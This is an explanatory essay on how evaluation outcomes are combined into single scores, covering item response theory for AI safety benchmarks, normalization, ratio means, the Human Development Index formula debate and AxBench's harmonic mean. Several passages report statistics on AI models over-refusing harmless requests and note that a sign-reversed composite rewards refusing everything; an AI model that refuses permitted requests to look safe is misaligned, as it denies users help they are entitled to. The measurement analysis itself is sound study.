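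Researchers who care about a cut-off can still use graded scores to estimate how many cases will cross it, if they know the shape of the distribution. In the first example, a measured shift of 0.2 implies that the share of cases more than two standard deviations above the untreated mean rises from 2.3% to 3.6%. That inference fails if the intervention also makes results more uniform. If it raises the mean by 0.2 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.85, the share above the cut-off falls to 1.7%. A researcher who recorded only the average would then report an improvement even though fewer cases crossed the cut-off.

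## Checking direction and scale before outcomes are combined

An average of several outcomes is easy to interpret only if a higher number is better on every outcome, and if a point on one can reasonably count as much as a point on another. Costs and error rates get worse as they rise, so people who build an index reverse their sign before adding them. Other outcomes can both seem to improve as they rise, yet tend to move in opposite directions. For example, a stricter safety filter tends to refuse more requests of every kind, which raises the score on a test that rewards refusing harmful requests and lowers it on one that rewards answering harmless ones.

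### From answers to abilities

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for such conflicts in eight safety benchmarks. They collected answers from 192 language models and first turned each model's answers on each benchmark into an estimate of ability. They used the two-parameter model from item response theory, the same family of methods that test designers use to choose questions of suitable difficulty. It gives the chance that a model passes a question as

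P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability. The question's *difficulty*, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its *discrimination*, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability near b. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0. If its discrimination is 2, a model with an ability of −1 passes 12% of the time and one with an ability of 1 passes 88% of the time. If its discrimination is 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so a pass is much weaker evidence of which model is better. In a safety benchmark, passing means giving the response that earns the point, such as a refusal, so "ability" describes how the model tends to respond more than how skilled it is.

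Under this formula, a question gives a²P(1 − P) of information about a model, so it is most useful when the model has an even chance of passing. A question with a discrimination of 2 gives about 100 times as much information about a model whose ability matches its difficulty as about a model three units above that, which almost always passes.

Ability estimates rank models almost exactly as pass rates do, but they space them differently. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports rank correlations of at least 0.97 between the two on each of six safety benchmarks. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% were nearly five units apart. Ability estimates can therefore separate models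 whose pass rates are all close to 100%. But on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, those two pass rates amount to 43 unsafe answers and one, so the highest estimates rest on very few failures.

The estimates also need more models than AI researchers usually have. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those questions kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods on simulated data under 18,000 conditions. They found that the methods able to handle large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings when there are few models, or when the models' abilities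 don't follow a bell curve.

### Eight safety benchmarks that don't measure one thing

Once each model had one ability on each benchmark, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could examine how the benchmarks relate to each other. *Factor analysis* is a search for a small number of unmeasured quantities, called factors, that would account for all the correlations between benchmarks. In the simplest case, with a single factor, a benchmark's *loading* is its correlation with that factor, and the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. If benchmarks P, Q and R have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.7, then P and Q should correlate at 0.72, P and R at −0.63, and Q and R at −0.56. The factor explains a share of the variance equal to the average squared loading, which here is 65%.

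In the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01) but correlated with contextual harm at 0.65. Some of the statistical criteria supported two factors rather than three, so the researchers treat "at least two" as the firm result.

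HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. All three load on the strictness factor, but OR-Bench-Hard loads with the opposite sign.

Averaging these three benchmarks as published therefore cancels much of what they share. If each has a standard deviation of 1 across models, then given their correlations, their average has a standard deviation of 0.46, compared with 0.58 for three uncorrelated benchmarks. Reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard raises it to 0.92. This doubles the spread between models without changing the random error in each score, so it also doubles the signal-to-noise ratio.

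Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the practical effect by checking how well 25 well-chosen questions could reproduce the composite's ranking of held-out models. The rank correlation was 0.79 with the original signs and 0.96 after they reversed the sign of OR-Bench-Hard. For the composite of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the correlation for 25 random questions from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of their methods for choosing questions achieved.

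But with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, a model earns points for refusing harmless requests, and one that refuses everything gets the highest possible score. The composite then measures strictness well, but it is a poor guide for choosing a safety filter, because the buyer wants harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered. Changing the sign of a score cannot make those two outcomes improve together. The researchers recommend reporting abilities separately when benchmarks diverge in this way.

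These correlations describe how existing models differ, which may not match what a particular intervention does. Two benchmarks can correlate at 0.89 across models because developers who train for one kind of refusal usually train for the other. A new filter that recognizes only HarmBench-style requests could still raise the HarmBench score without changing the SORRY-Bench score. Anyone testing an intervention should therefore also check how the outcomes change together when it is applied to the same model.

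### Mixed signals inside a benchmark

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues began by fitting a single ability to each benchmark. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption of a single ability for HarmBench, using results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a leaderboard that averages five safety benchmarks. They wanted to study all four of the leaderboard's datasets that might measure refusal of harmful requests, but the other three had ceiling effects, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%.

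HarmBench includes direct harmful requests, harmful requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the rest. The best model with a single ability gave the actual results a geometric average probability of 72%, compared with 77% for a model with a separate ability for each kind of request. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but ability on copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. The researchers suggest that whether a language model reproduces song lyrics depends mostly on what it memorized in training, rather than on whether it judges a request harmful.

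Much of the separation seems to come from those copyright questions. Without them, a model with two abilities outperformed a matching model with one only slightly, by 75.7% to 74.6%. This result gives weak support for reporting direct and contextual requests separately, and better support for removing copyright questions from a score labelled "refusal".

When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, the two groups still performed differently on 13 questions. When they matched the models on ability at each kind of question, a difference remained on only one. The 13 differences may have appeared because a single score combines different behaviours, but the researchers caution that finer matching can also hide real differences between developers. The groups were small, with 21 and 11 models.

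Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to 16 benchmarks and 100 models. The analysis used no labels for what each benchmark was meant to measure. It produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. BBQ, a social bias test that people usually group with safety benchmarks, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Its questions require a model to keep track of who did what, so a low score may reflect reasoning errors rather than bias.

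WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge of subjects such as biology, had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning, because a model scores well on it by failing to supply that knowledge. If an intervention makes a model generally more capable, the model's WMDP score will tend to fall while its BBQ score rises, and a safety average that includes both may show no change.

Ai2's table gives HarmBench a correlation of −0.90 with the safety dimension, although the accompanying text describes HarmBench as tracking safety. The most likely explanation is that the dimension runs from safe to unsafe. In these statistical models, reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data can't determine which end of a dimension is "high", and someone has to decide by looking at the questions.

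The dimensions also depend on which benchmarks and models are analyzed. Ai2 found one safety dimension in a set that included six reasoning benchmarks, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two or three dimensions in a set of only safety benchmarks. All of Ai2's models date from March 2025 or earlier.

### Indexes that combine different things on purpose

Low or negative correlations don't rule out combining outcomes, because a score need not measure a single underlying trait. *Indexing vs. Measuring* contrasts temperature with socioeconomic status. Temperature causes the readings on several thermometers, so the readings should agree. Socioeconomic status is instead made up of things like income and education, and a person can have a lot of one and little of the other.

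Statisticians call the first kind of model *reflective* and the second *formative*. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) writes a reflective model as

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where η is the underlying trait, xᵢ is one indicator of it, λᵢ is the indicator's loading and εᵢ is error. A formative model reverses the relationship:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

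where the γ's are weights and ζ is an error term. In a reflective model, dropping one of several good indicators costs some precision but leaves the subject unchanged. In a formative model, it changes what the index is about. A wellbeing index without health is an index of something else, however weakly health correlates with the other indicators.

*Position* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, explains that in a reflective model, a change in the underlying trait appears as consistent changes in its indicators. If a training method makes an AI model stricter, its scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench should both rise and its score on OR-Bench-Hard should fall. If only the HarmBench score changes, the method has probably changed something narrower than strictness. A formative index doesn't predict any such pattern, so it can't provide this check.

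Some measurement theorists reject formative indicators. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) reply that many critics fail to distinguish indicators that cause a real underlying trait from indicators that people add up to make a composite. They also argue that several of the supposed defects affect every kind of indicator. Most safety averages are best seen as composites, since few people think that refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones are effects of a single cause.

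Anyone who defends a safety average as a formative index must justify its weights. Suppose a filter raises the refusal rate by 10 points on both harmful and harmless requests. Whether the filter is an improvement depends on how much a wrongly refused request matters compared with a wrongly answered one, which can't be determined from correlations. Equal weights need justification too. Five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used reward refusing harmful requests, and one rewards answering harmless ones. If a model refused 10 points more often on all six and its other two scores stayed the same, its equally weighted average would rise by (5 × 10 − 10)/8, or 5 points.

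Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank overall safety well enough for some purposes, but they object to treating it as a measure of a single attribute. A developer who publishes an index with its weights can reasonably say a model scores higher on that index, but needs evidence like theirs to say the model has more of a trait called safety.

### Three ways to reach a common scale

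Even outcomes that point the same way may come in different units, such as percentages, seconds and dollars. *Normalization* rescales them so that people can combine them. Three methods are common:

| Method | Formula | What an entry's score depends on besides its own result |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | The lowest and highest results in the comparison |
| z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | Every result in the comparison |
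| Ratio to a baseline | x / baseline result | The result of the chosen baseline |

Min-max scaling and z-scores can reverse the order of two interventions when another is added to the comparison. Suppose A scores 90 and 40 on two outcomes, B scores 80 and 60, and C scores 70 and 50. Min-max scaling converts these to 1 and 0 for A, 0.5 and 1 for B, and 0 and 0.5 for C, so B's average is higher than A's (0.75 to 0.50). Now add D, which scores 70 and 0. D is no better than the others on either outcome, but it widens the range of the second outcome from 20 points to 60. A's converted score on that outcome rises from 0 to 0.67, and its average is now higher than B's (0.83 to 0.75). With z-scores, B's average is also higher before D is added (0.61 to 0), and A's is higher afterwards (0.81 to 0.64).

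Nothing about A or B changed when D was added. Before then, a point on one outcome counted as much as a point on the other because both had a range of 20. Afterwards, a point on the first outcome counted three times as much as a point on the second. Normalization therefore affects how much a point on each outcome counts, even when the stated weights are equal.

Min-max scaling can also magnify noise. If scores range from 92 to 94 on one outcome and from 20 to 90 on another, it stretches both ranges to run from 0 to 1. A two-point difference on the first outcome, which may be due to chance, then counts as much as a 70-point difference on the second. Fixing the endpoints in advance, such as 0 and 100 for a percentage, remedies both problems. B then beats A by 70 to 65 whether or not D is included. But outcomes measured in seconds or dollars may have no natural upper limit, and whoever picks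 one is again deciding how much that outcome counts relative to the others.

### Ratios and the choice of reference

Ratios to a baseline look less arbitrary, because "twice as fast as the old version" has a plain meaning. But computer scientists have known since the 1980s that averages of such ratios can contradict themselves. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that the ordinary (arithmetic) average of normalized results leads to mistaken conclusions. Figures from a later article show the problem. Computer A takes 1 second to run one program and 1,000 seconds to run another, while computer B takes 10 and 100.

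| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's time divided by A's | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 | 1 |
| A's time divided by B's | 0.1 | 10 | 5.05 | 1 |

If A is the reference, B seems to take about five times as long. If B is the reference, A does. The geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, gives a tie in both cases. It always gives the same ranking whichever reference people choose, because dividing every entry's results by the same baseline divides all their geometric means by the same amount. Fleming and Wallace recommended it for that reason. (It also penalizes uneven results, which is a separate reason to choose or avoid it.)

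Those running times come from *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988), in which Smith called the geometric mean "consistently wrong". A needs 1,001 seconds to run both programs and B needs 110, about a ninth of the time. The geometric mean gives them the same score, so it leaves out the most important fact. Taking the arithmetic mean of their speeds is even more misleading. Each program performs 100 million operations, so A averages 50.1 million operations per second and B averages 5.5 million, which makes the slower computer look nine times faster.

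Smith also reanalysed an example from Fleming and Wallace's article with three processors and two programs, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Processor Y had the longest weighted average time, at 38 against 28 and 32, but the lowest weighted geometric mean. Smith advised adding up the times first and dividing by a reference afterwards, so that the reference can't affect the order of the processors.

That advice assumes that the goal is to minimize total time, which depends on how often people run each program. If they run program 1 more than 100 times for every run of program 2, A finishes first. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) disputes Smith's assumption because the programs in a benchmark suite are usually examples, which nobody runs one after another as a single job. The article proposes choosing the mean by asking which changes should count equally. If halving any program's time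 is equally valuable, the geometric mean is right. If saving a second on any program is equally valuable, the right choice is the ordinary average of the times, or the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) when the data are speeds.

The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean often makes little difference, but it matters more when results vary widely from program to program. *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018) recalculated the results of eight computer security papers that should, by its standard, have used the geometric mean to report how much a defence slows a program. The arithmetic mean differed by less than 1% in four of them and overstated the slowdown by 2% to 16% in another three. In the eighth, it was more than twice the geometric mean.

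Smith's solution isn't available for most AI benchmarks, because a refusal rate and a cost in dollars can't be added the way two times in seconds can. Nematallah's question still applies, and it has an awkward answer for percentages. Suppose an intervention raises accuracy from 98% to 99% on one task and lowers it from 60% to 50% on another. The geometric mean of the accuracy ratios shows an 8% decline. But the error rate fell from 2% to 1% on the first task and rose from 40% to 50% on the second, so the geometric mean of the error ratios shows a 21% improvement. The geometric mean removes the effect of choosing a reference, but the result can still depend on whether one counts successes or failures.

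### Reference and scale in a current benchmark

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these choices matter for current AI agents. In the benchmark, an agent must make 32 working scientific programs run faster without changing what they compute. The main score is the average share of running time saved. A program that runs twice as fast scores 0.5, and one that is incorrect or no faster scores zero. The researchers also report the geometric mean speedup, counting a failure as no speedup.

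Which of the 16 agents is best depends on the summary used. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved an average of 67.4% of running time and Claude Opus 5.5 saved 59.4%, but Opus had the higher geometric mean speedup, at 3.94 against 3.83. Very large speedups add little to the average time saved, since going from 10 to 100 times as fast raises the saving on a task only from 90% to 99%. In the geometric mean, each doubling of speed counts equally. For example, an agent that doubles the speed of two programs saves an average of 50% of running time, while an agent that leaves one program unchanged and makes the other eight times as fast saves 44%. The second agent has the higher geometric mean, at 2.83 against 2.

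Opus sped up slightly more tasks than Sonnet by at least 10 times, while Sonnet made every program at least 1.25 times faster. Three of Opus's runs counted as failures because the provider's safety system stopped them. Each agent had only one scored run per task, and the 95% interval for Sonnet's lead in time saved ran from 0 to 17.3 points, so the data don't firmly establish either ranking.

Scale also affects how much each task counts. In an earlier version of the benchmark with 12 agents, two of the 32 tasks accounted for 22.1% of all points when scored by time saved and 38.4% on a logarithmic scale, though all tasks had equal weight. Liu and colleagues compared seven scoring rules on those results. GPT-6 Astra came first under six, and Hy4-Preview came first under the uncapped logarithmic rule. The other changes in ranking were between agents within 2 percentage points of each other on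 the main score.

An agent's score depends on which reference program its result is compared with. Liu and colleagues tried replacing each original program with a reference that had the same code but better build and runtime settings. Every agent in the current version of the benchmark lost between 0.5 and 2.4 points, and only agents with close scores changed rank. Most of GPT-6 Astra's loss came from GROMACS, a molecular simulation program. The agent had made it about 2.2 times as fast, but better settings alone made it 2.23 times as fast. The agent therefore saved more than half the original program's running time but no time compared with the well-configured one.

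Using the best result so far as the reference had a larger effect. In the earlier version, the best speedup by any of the 12 agents was 1.002 times on one task and 89 times on another. A scale running from the original program to the best result gives both the full score. On a third task, the best agent had saved about 2% of running time, so a timing error of one percentage point could move a score by nearly half the scale. In the researchers' own checks, timings of unchanged programs varied by up to about 2%.

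They also took the harmonic mean of each agent's speedup as a fraction of the best. Kimi K3 fell from 11th place to last, almost entirely because it achieved no speedup on the task where the best speedup was 89 times. That task alone contributed 2.8 to its average reciprocal of 4.7. Hy4-Preview overtook GPT-6 Astra for first place. The best speedup also changes whenever a new agent sets a record, so an old agent's score can fall without being rerun. The geometric mean would keep the order the same, as Fleming and Wallace's argument implies, but each agent's score would still change.

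### Metrics that share only a name

Outcomes that share a name can appear to share a scale. Solanke's catalogue of AI safety benchmarks lists metrics called "safety score" that measure different things. In NESSiE, the score measures whether a model avoids leaking forbidden information. In CASTLE, it is an equally weighted score for safety towards particular users, and in MedSafetyBench it is a weighted score for medical safety. A score of 0.8 would therefore mean something different on each benchmark.

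Refusal metrics can differ in direction as well. SafetyPrompts reports a refusal rate for harmful requests, where higher is better, while OR-Bench reports one for harmless requests, where lower is better. "Attack success rate", which measures how often attacks get a model to misbehave, can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attack strategies that succeed at least once. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed but they use only two of ten strategies, the rate is 40% by the first definition and 20% by the second.

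Even a metric with a standard formula can produce different scores for the same system. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged, so it depends on which class the researcher is trying to detect. Suppose a filter checks 100 requests, 10 of them harmful. It catches 8 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones. Its F1 score is 0.57 for detecting harmful requests, 0.93 for detecting harmless ones and 0.75 averaged over the two classes. Among the benchmarks in the catalogue, GuardEval reports the average over classes, WildGuardMix reports a plain F1 and MiniCheck calculates F1 for individual factual claims.

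Solanke acknowledges that nobody has yet counted these mismatches across the whole catalogue, so we don't know how common they are. The proposed remedy is for every benchmark to publish a register that lists each metric's exact definition, who or what judges the answers, how the results are combined and where the metric departs from standard usage.

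## Weighting outcomes and deciding how far one may offset another

Once the outcomes share a direction and a scale, whoever builds the score has to choose weights and a rule for combining the outcomes. The rule determines *compensation*, the degree to which a good result on one outcome offsets a bad result on another. In an average, a large enough gain on one outcome can make up for a loss on another, but if the score is the value of the lowest outcome, gains on other outcomes can't make up for a loss on that one.

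### Four rules and their exchange rates

Suppose an intervention has two outcomes, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, with weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to 1. With equal weights, four common rules score the profiles (0.90, 0.10) and (0.50, 0.45) as follows:

| Rule | Formula | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| Geometric mean | x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ | 0.300 | 0.474 |
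| Harmonic mean | 1 / (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂) | 0.180 | 0.474 |
| Minimum | the lower of x₁ and x₂ | 0.100 | 0.450 |

The uneven profile comes first under the arithmetic mean and second under the other three rules, but different weights could change that. It comes first under the arithmetic mean if its strong outcome has a weight above 0.47, under the geometric mean if the weight is above 0.72, and under the harmonic mean if it is above 0.90. Weights don't affect the minimum, so the even profile always comes first under that rule.

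Each rule implies an exchange rate, the amount x₁ must rise to keep the score the same when x₂ falls slightly. Under the arithmetic mean, a loss of d on x₂ lowers the score by w₂d, so x₁ must rise by (w₂/w₁)d. The logarithm of the geometric mean is w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂, and a small loss d lowers ln x₂ by d/x₂, so a point counts for more when x₂ is low. Under the harmonic mean, a small loss d raises 1/x₂ by d/x₂², so the effect grows with the square of 1/x₂.

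| Rule | Points of x₁ that offset a one-point loss on x₂ | At (0.90, 0.10), equal weights | At (0.50, 0.45), equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | w₂/w₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | (w₂/w₁) × (x₁/x₂) | 9 | 1.1 |
| Harmonic mean | (w₂/w₁) × (x₁/x₂)² | 81 | 1.2 |
| Minimum | no amount, if x₂ is the lower | no amount | no amount |

These rates hold only for very small changes. If x₂ falls from 0.10 to 0.09, the geometric mean stays the same only if x₁ rises from 0.90 to 1.00, the top of the scale. Under the harmonic mean, no finite rise in x₁ would offset the fall.

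Rules that penalize weak outcomes also magnify noise in them. Suppose an intervention scores 0.90 on one outcome and has a true success rate of 2% on the other, measured with 100 questions. Chance could easily produce one success or three. The harmonic mean would then be 0.02 or 0.06, a threefold difference, while the arithmetic mean would be 0.455 or 0.465.

### The Human Development Index changes its rule

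The best-known dispute over compensation concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), the United Nations' combined measure of health, education and income. For its first 20 years, the index was an arithmetic mean of these three dimensions. In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched to an equally weighted geometric mean. It also replaced most of the indicators and changed the lowest and highest values it used to rescale them.

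Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), who worked in the UNDP office that produces the index, explain the choice of the geometric mean in *Measuring Wellbeing*. Under the old formula, the priority a country should give to health didn't depend on how healthy its people already were. They considered this wrong because people need a basic level of each dimension to benefit from the others. For example, schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. They chose the geometric mean as a compromise between letting one dimension offset another without limit and allowing no offset at all. Another advantage is that multiplying one dimension by a constant doesn't change the ranking.

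That advantage doesn't extend to the choice of minimum, which the index subtracts first. The 2010 index set the minimum life expectancy at 20 years and the minimum income at $163 per person. A country at the minimum on any dimension scores zero overall, whatever its other results. Klugman and Kovacevic therefore suggest treating the minimums as subsistence levels, below which a society couldn't survive.

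The exchange rate between income and life expectancy follows from the formula. The index takes the logarithm of income, so a country with income Y and life expectancy L has an income score proportional to ln(Y/163) and a health score proportional to L − 20. Under the geometric mean, a small change has the same effect on the index if it changes either score by the same percentage. One year of life expectancy is therefore worth

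Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

dollars of annual income per person. Under an arithmetic mean with the same limits (maximums of $108,211 and 83.2 years), it would be worth Y × ln(108,211/163) / (83.2 − 20), or about 10.3% of income in every country. For two illustrative countries, the results are:

| Value of one year of life expectancy | Income $176, life expectancy 47 | Income $80,000, life expectancy 76 |
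|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $18 | $8,200 |
| Geometric mean | $0.50 | $8,850 |

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), the economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, calculated these values for real countries. Under the index, a year of life was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The value was more than 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher. If a policy in Zimbabwe raised annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened life expectancy by a year, the index would rise. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

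In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research on the report, replied that the index measures people's capabilities, meaning their opportunities to lead lives they value, not their welfare. Income adds a great deal to those opportunities when people are very poor and little when they are rich, so a dollar should count for much more in Zimbabwe than in a rich country. He also argued that this pattern follows from any rule under which a dimension matters more when it is low. After an HIV epidemic, for example, a country should give health more priority than before, which the old formula couldn't reflect. In his view, the new formula had little practical effect on Africa's standing, since the region's average score was 62.3% of the world average and would have been 64.1% under the old formula.

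Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that the old formula should not have let dimensions offset each other at a constant rate. But he pointed out that anyone who cares how far they can do so already cares about exchange rates. He preferred Satya Chakravarty's index, which also limits how far dimensions can offset each other but avoids placing a very low value on a year of life. Rodríguez objected that Ravallion had dropped the special treatment of income in his version without giving an ethical reason.

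Ravallion has the stronger argument about exchange rates. Calling the index a measure of capabilities doesn't change which policies raise it. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the minimum that a few cents made a large proportional difference to its income score. The rule that raises the priority of health after an epidemic therefore also made a year of life worth almost nothing there. That result depends heavily on the minimum income, which is an arbitrary choice. If the minimum were $100 instead of $163, a year of life in the poor country in the table would be worth about $3.70, seven times as much.

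UNDP has a stronger defence in how the index ranks countries. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* finds that the competing formulas mostly rank countries alike, and that the 2010 index arguably does better where they differ. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that Chakravarty's indexes have more sensible exchange rates but the HDI produces more sensible rankings. Countries usually differ by a lot on all three dimensions, so the exchange rate seldom determines which ranks higher. It matters much more when assessing a single policy that improves one dimension but worsens another.

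Economists have continued to disagree about the formula. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls Ravallion's criticism "compelling". Fleurbaey (2019), in *On Human Development Indicators*, responds to Anand by defending some limit on how far one outcome may offset another. He argues that balanced development is valuable for individuals and societies, and that this limit is compatible with giving priority to lives in poor countries.

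### Stated weights and actual influence

Even in an arithmetic mean, where the exchange rate is constant, an outcome's effect on the ranking depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. Suppose two uncorrelated benchmarks each have a weight of one half. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on the first and 2 points on the second, the first accounts for 100/(100 + 4), or 96%, of the variance in the average, so the ranking will be almost the same as on the first benchmark alone.

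Correlation has a similar effect. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a dean who averages three scores for each member of staff: publications, teaching and administration. All three have a variance of 1. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and neither correlates with publications. The variance of the three scores' sum is 3 + 2 × 0.7, or 4.4. The squared correlation of each score with the average is then

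- 1²/4.4, or 0.23, for publications
- (1 + 0.7)²/4.4, or 0.66, for teaching and for administration.

Teaching therefore has almost three times as much influence as publications, although the weights are equal. People who are good at teaching also tend to be good at administration, so the average largely counts the same strength twice.

Paruolo and colleagues define an outcome's influence as the share of the score's variance that would disappear, on average, if every entry had the same result on that outcome. When the score and the outcome are linearly related, this share equals the square of their correlation. The shares can add up to more than 100% because correlated outcomes account for some of the same variance.

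They applied the measure to six published indexes. In a 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had 20% of the weight but only 9% of the total influence. In the 2009 HDI, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and income a weight of 33%, yet fixing either one would have removed more than 80% of the variance in the index. The researchers call the HDI's weights "little more than cosmetic" because its four indicators were so closely correlated.

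Changing the weights often can't give each category its intended influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weight to the sustainable use of resources and to a category called "sustainable world", but the first explained 64% of the variance and the second 6%. To make their influence equal, the index's makers would have had to set the weights at 0.16 and 0.41. For the four other indexes that the researchers tested in this way, no set of positive weights would have produced the intended balance.

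Their benchmark for a good match is open to question, however. They compare the ratio of two outcomes' influence with the ratio of their weights. When outcomes are unrelated and have equal variance, influence is proportional to the square of the weight, so doubling a weight quadruples the influence. An index would then fail this test even if its outcomes had none of the problems the researchers describe. An older measure, the "effective weight", has the same mismatch. It is the covariance between the weighted outcome and the score, divided by the score's variance, and it is also proportional to the square of the weight under the same conditions. Effective weights always add up to 100%, but some can be negative.

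An index can balance the influence of its components well and still set poor exchange rates between them. By Paruolo and colleagues' measure, the 2010 HDI was the best balanced of the six, with influences between 84% and 90%, yet it also valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at 51 cents. For someone comparing interventions, the exchange rate usually matters more. If an intervention raises the dean's publication score by one point and changes no other score, the average rises by a third of a point, regardless of how the scores correlate among staff. Changing the weights to equalize influence would also change that rate.

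Checking how much each outcome affects the ranking can still show that a summary score is described misleadingly. If safety filters differ widely in how often they refuse requests but barely differ in accuracy, an average of the two outcomes will rank the filters mostly by refusals. That ranking may be right, but the developer shouldn't describe it as reflecting both outcomes equally.

### The OECD handbook and rules without compensation

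The standard guide to these choices is a 2008 handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It divides building an index into ten steps. The builder first writes down what the index is meant to measure, selects the data, fills in missing values and studies how the indicators relate to each other. The builder then normalizes the indicators before weighting and aggregating them. In the last four steps, the builder tests how far the results depend on earlier choices, examines the individual indicators to see what drives the scores, compares the index with other measures and decides how to present it.

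Builders can derive weights from the data or ask people for them. One way to ask is budget allocation, in which experts divide, say, 100 tokens among the indicators and give more to the important ones. Paruolo and colleagues use this method to show that experts commonly think they are stating each indicator's importance, when an arithmetic mean uses the ratios of their tokens as exchange rates. An expert who gives health 40 tokens and income 20 may never have considered whether one point of health should offset two points of income.

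Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo proposed a *non-compensatory* method in which weights express how important each indicator is. For each pair of entries, it adds up the weights of the indicators on which the first is better, and does the same for the second. It then chooses the overall ranking with the most total weight in its favor across all pairs. The size of an entry's lead on an indicator doesn't matter, so a very high score on one indicator can't make up for low scores on others.

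Ignoring the size of differences can produce a poor ranking. Suppose intervention A scores 95, 60 and 60 on three equally important outcomes, and B scores 60, 61 and 61. B ranks first because it is better on two of the three, but A has the higher arithmetic mean, at 71.7 to 60.7, and most people would probably choose it. The method suits outcomes whose scales mean little beyond their order, but is a poor choice when a 35-point lead is real and valuable.

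### A harmonic mean in AI: AxBench

AI researchers also use rules that limit how far one outcome may offset another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to make a language model bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. A developer can ask for this in the prompt, train the model further or *steer* it by altering its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it writes). Strong steering often makes a model mention the concept but ignore the question or write nonsense.

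The researchers therefore had another language model rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it includes the concept, whether it addresses the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
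| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

A zero on any rating makes the harmonic mean zero, which is useful in cases like the last row. An unsteered model will usually write a fluent, relevant answer that doesn't mention the concept, so an arithmetic mean would give 1.33 out of 2 to an intervention that did nothing.

The rule also makes the score behave much like a pass rate. With three possible ratings, an answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, and every answer without a zero scores at least 1. A method's average score therefore limits how many of its answers avoided a zero, as the last column here shows:

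| Method | Average score | Answers with no zero rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| LoReFT (a form of further training) | 0.741 | 37–74% |
| ReFT-r1 (steering with a direction learned from examples) | 0.543 | 27–54% |
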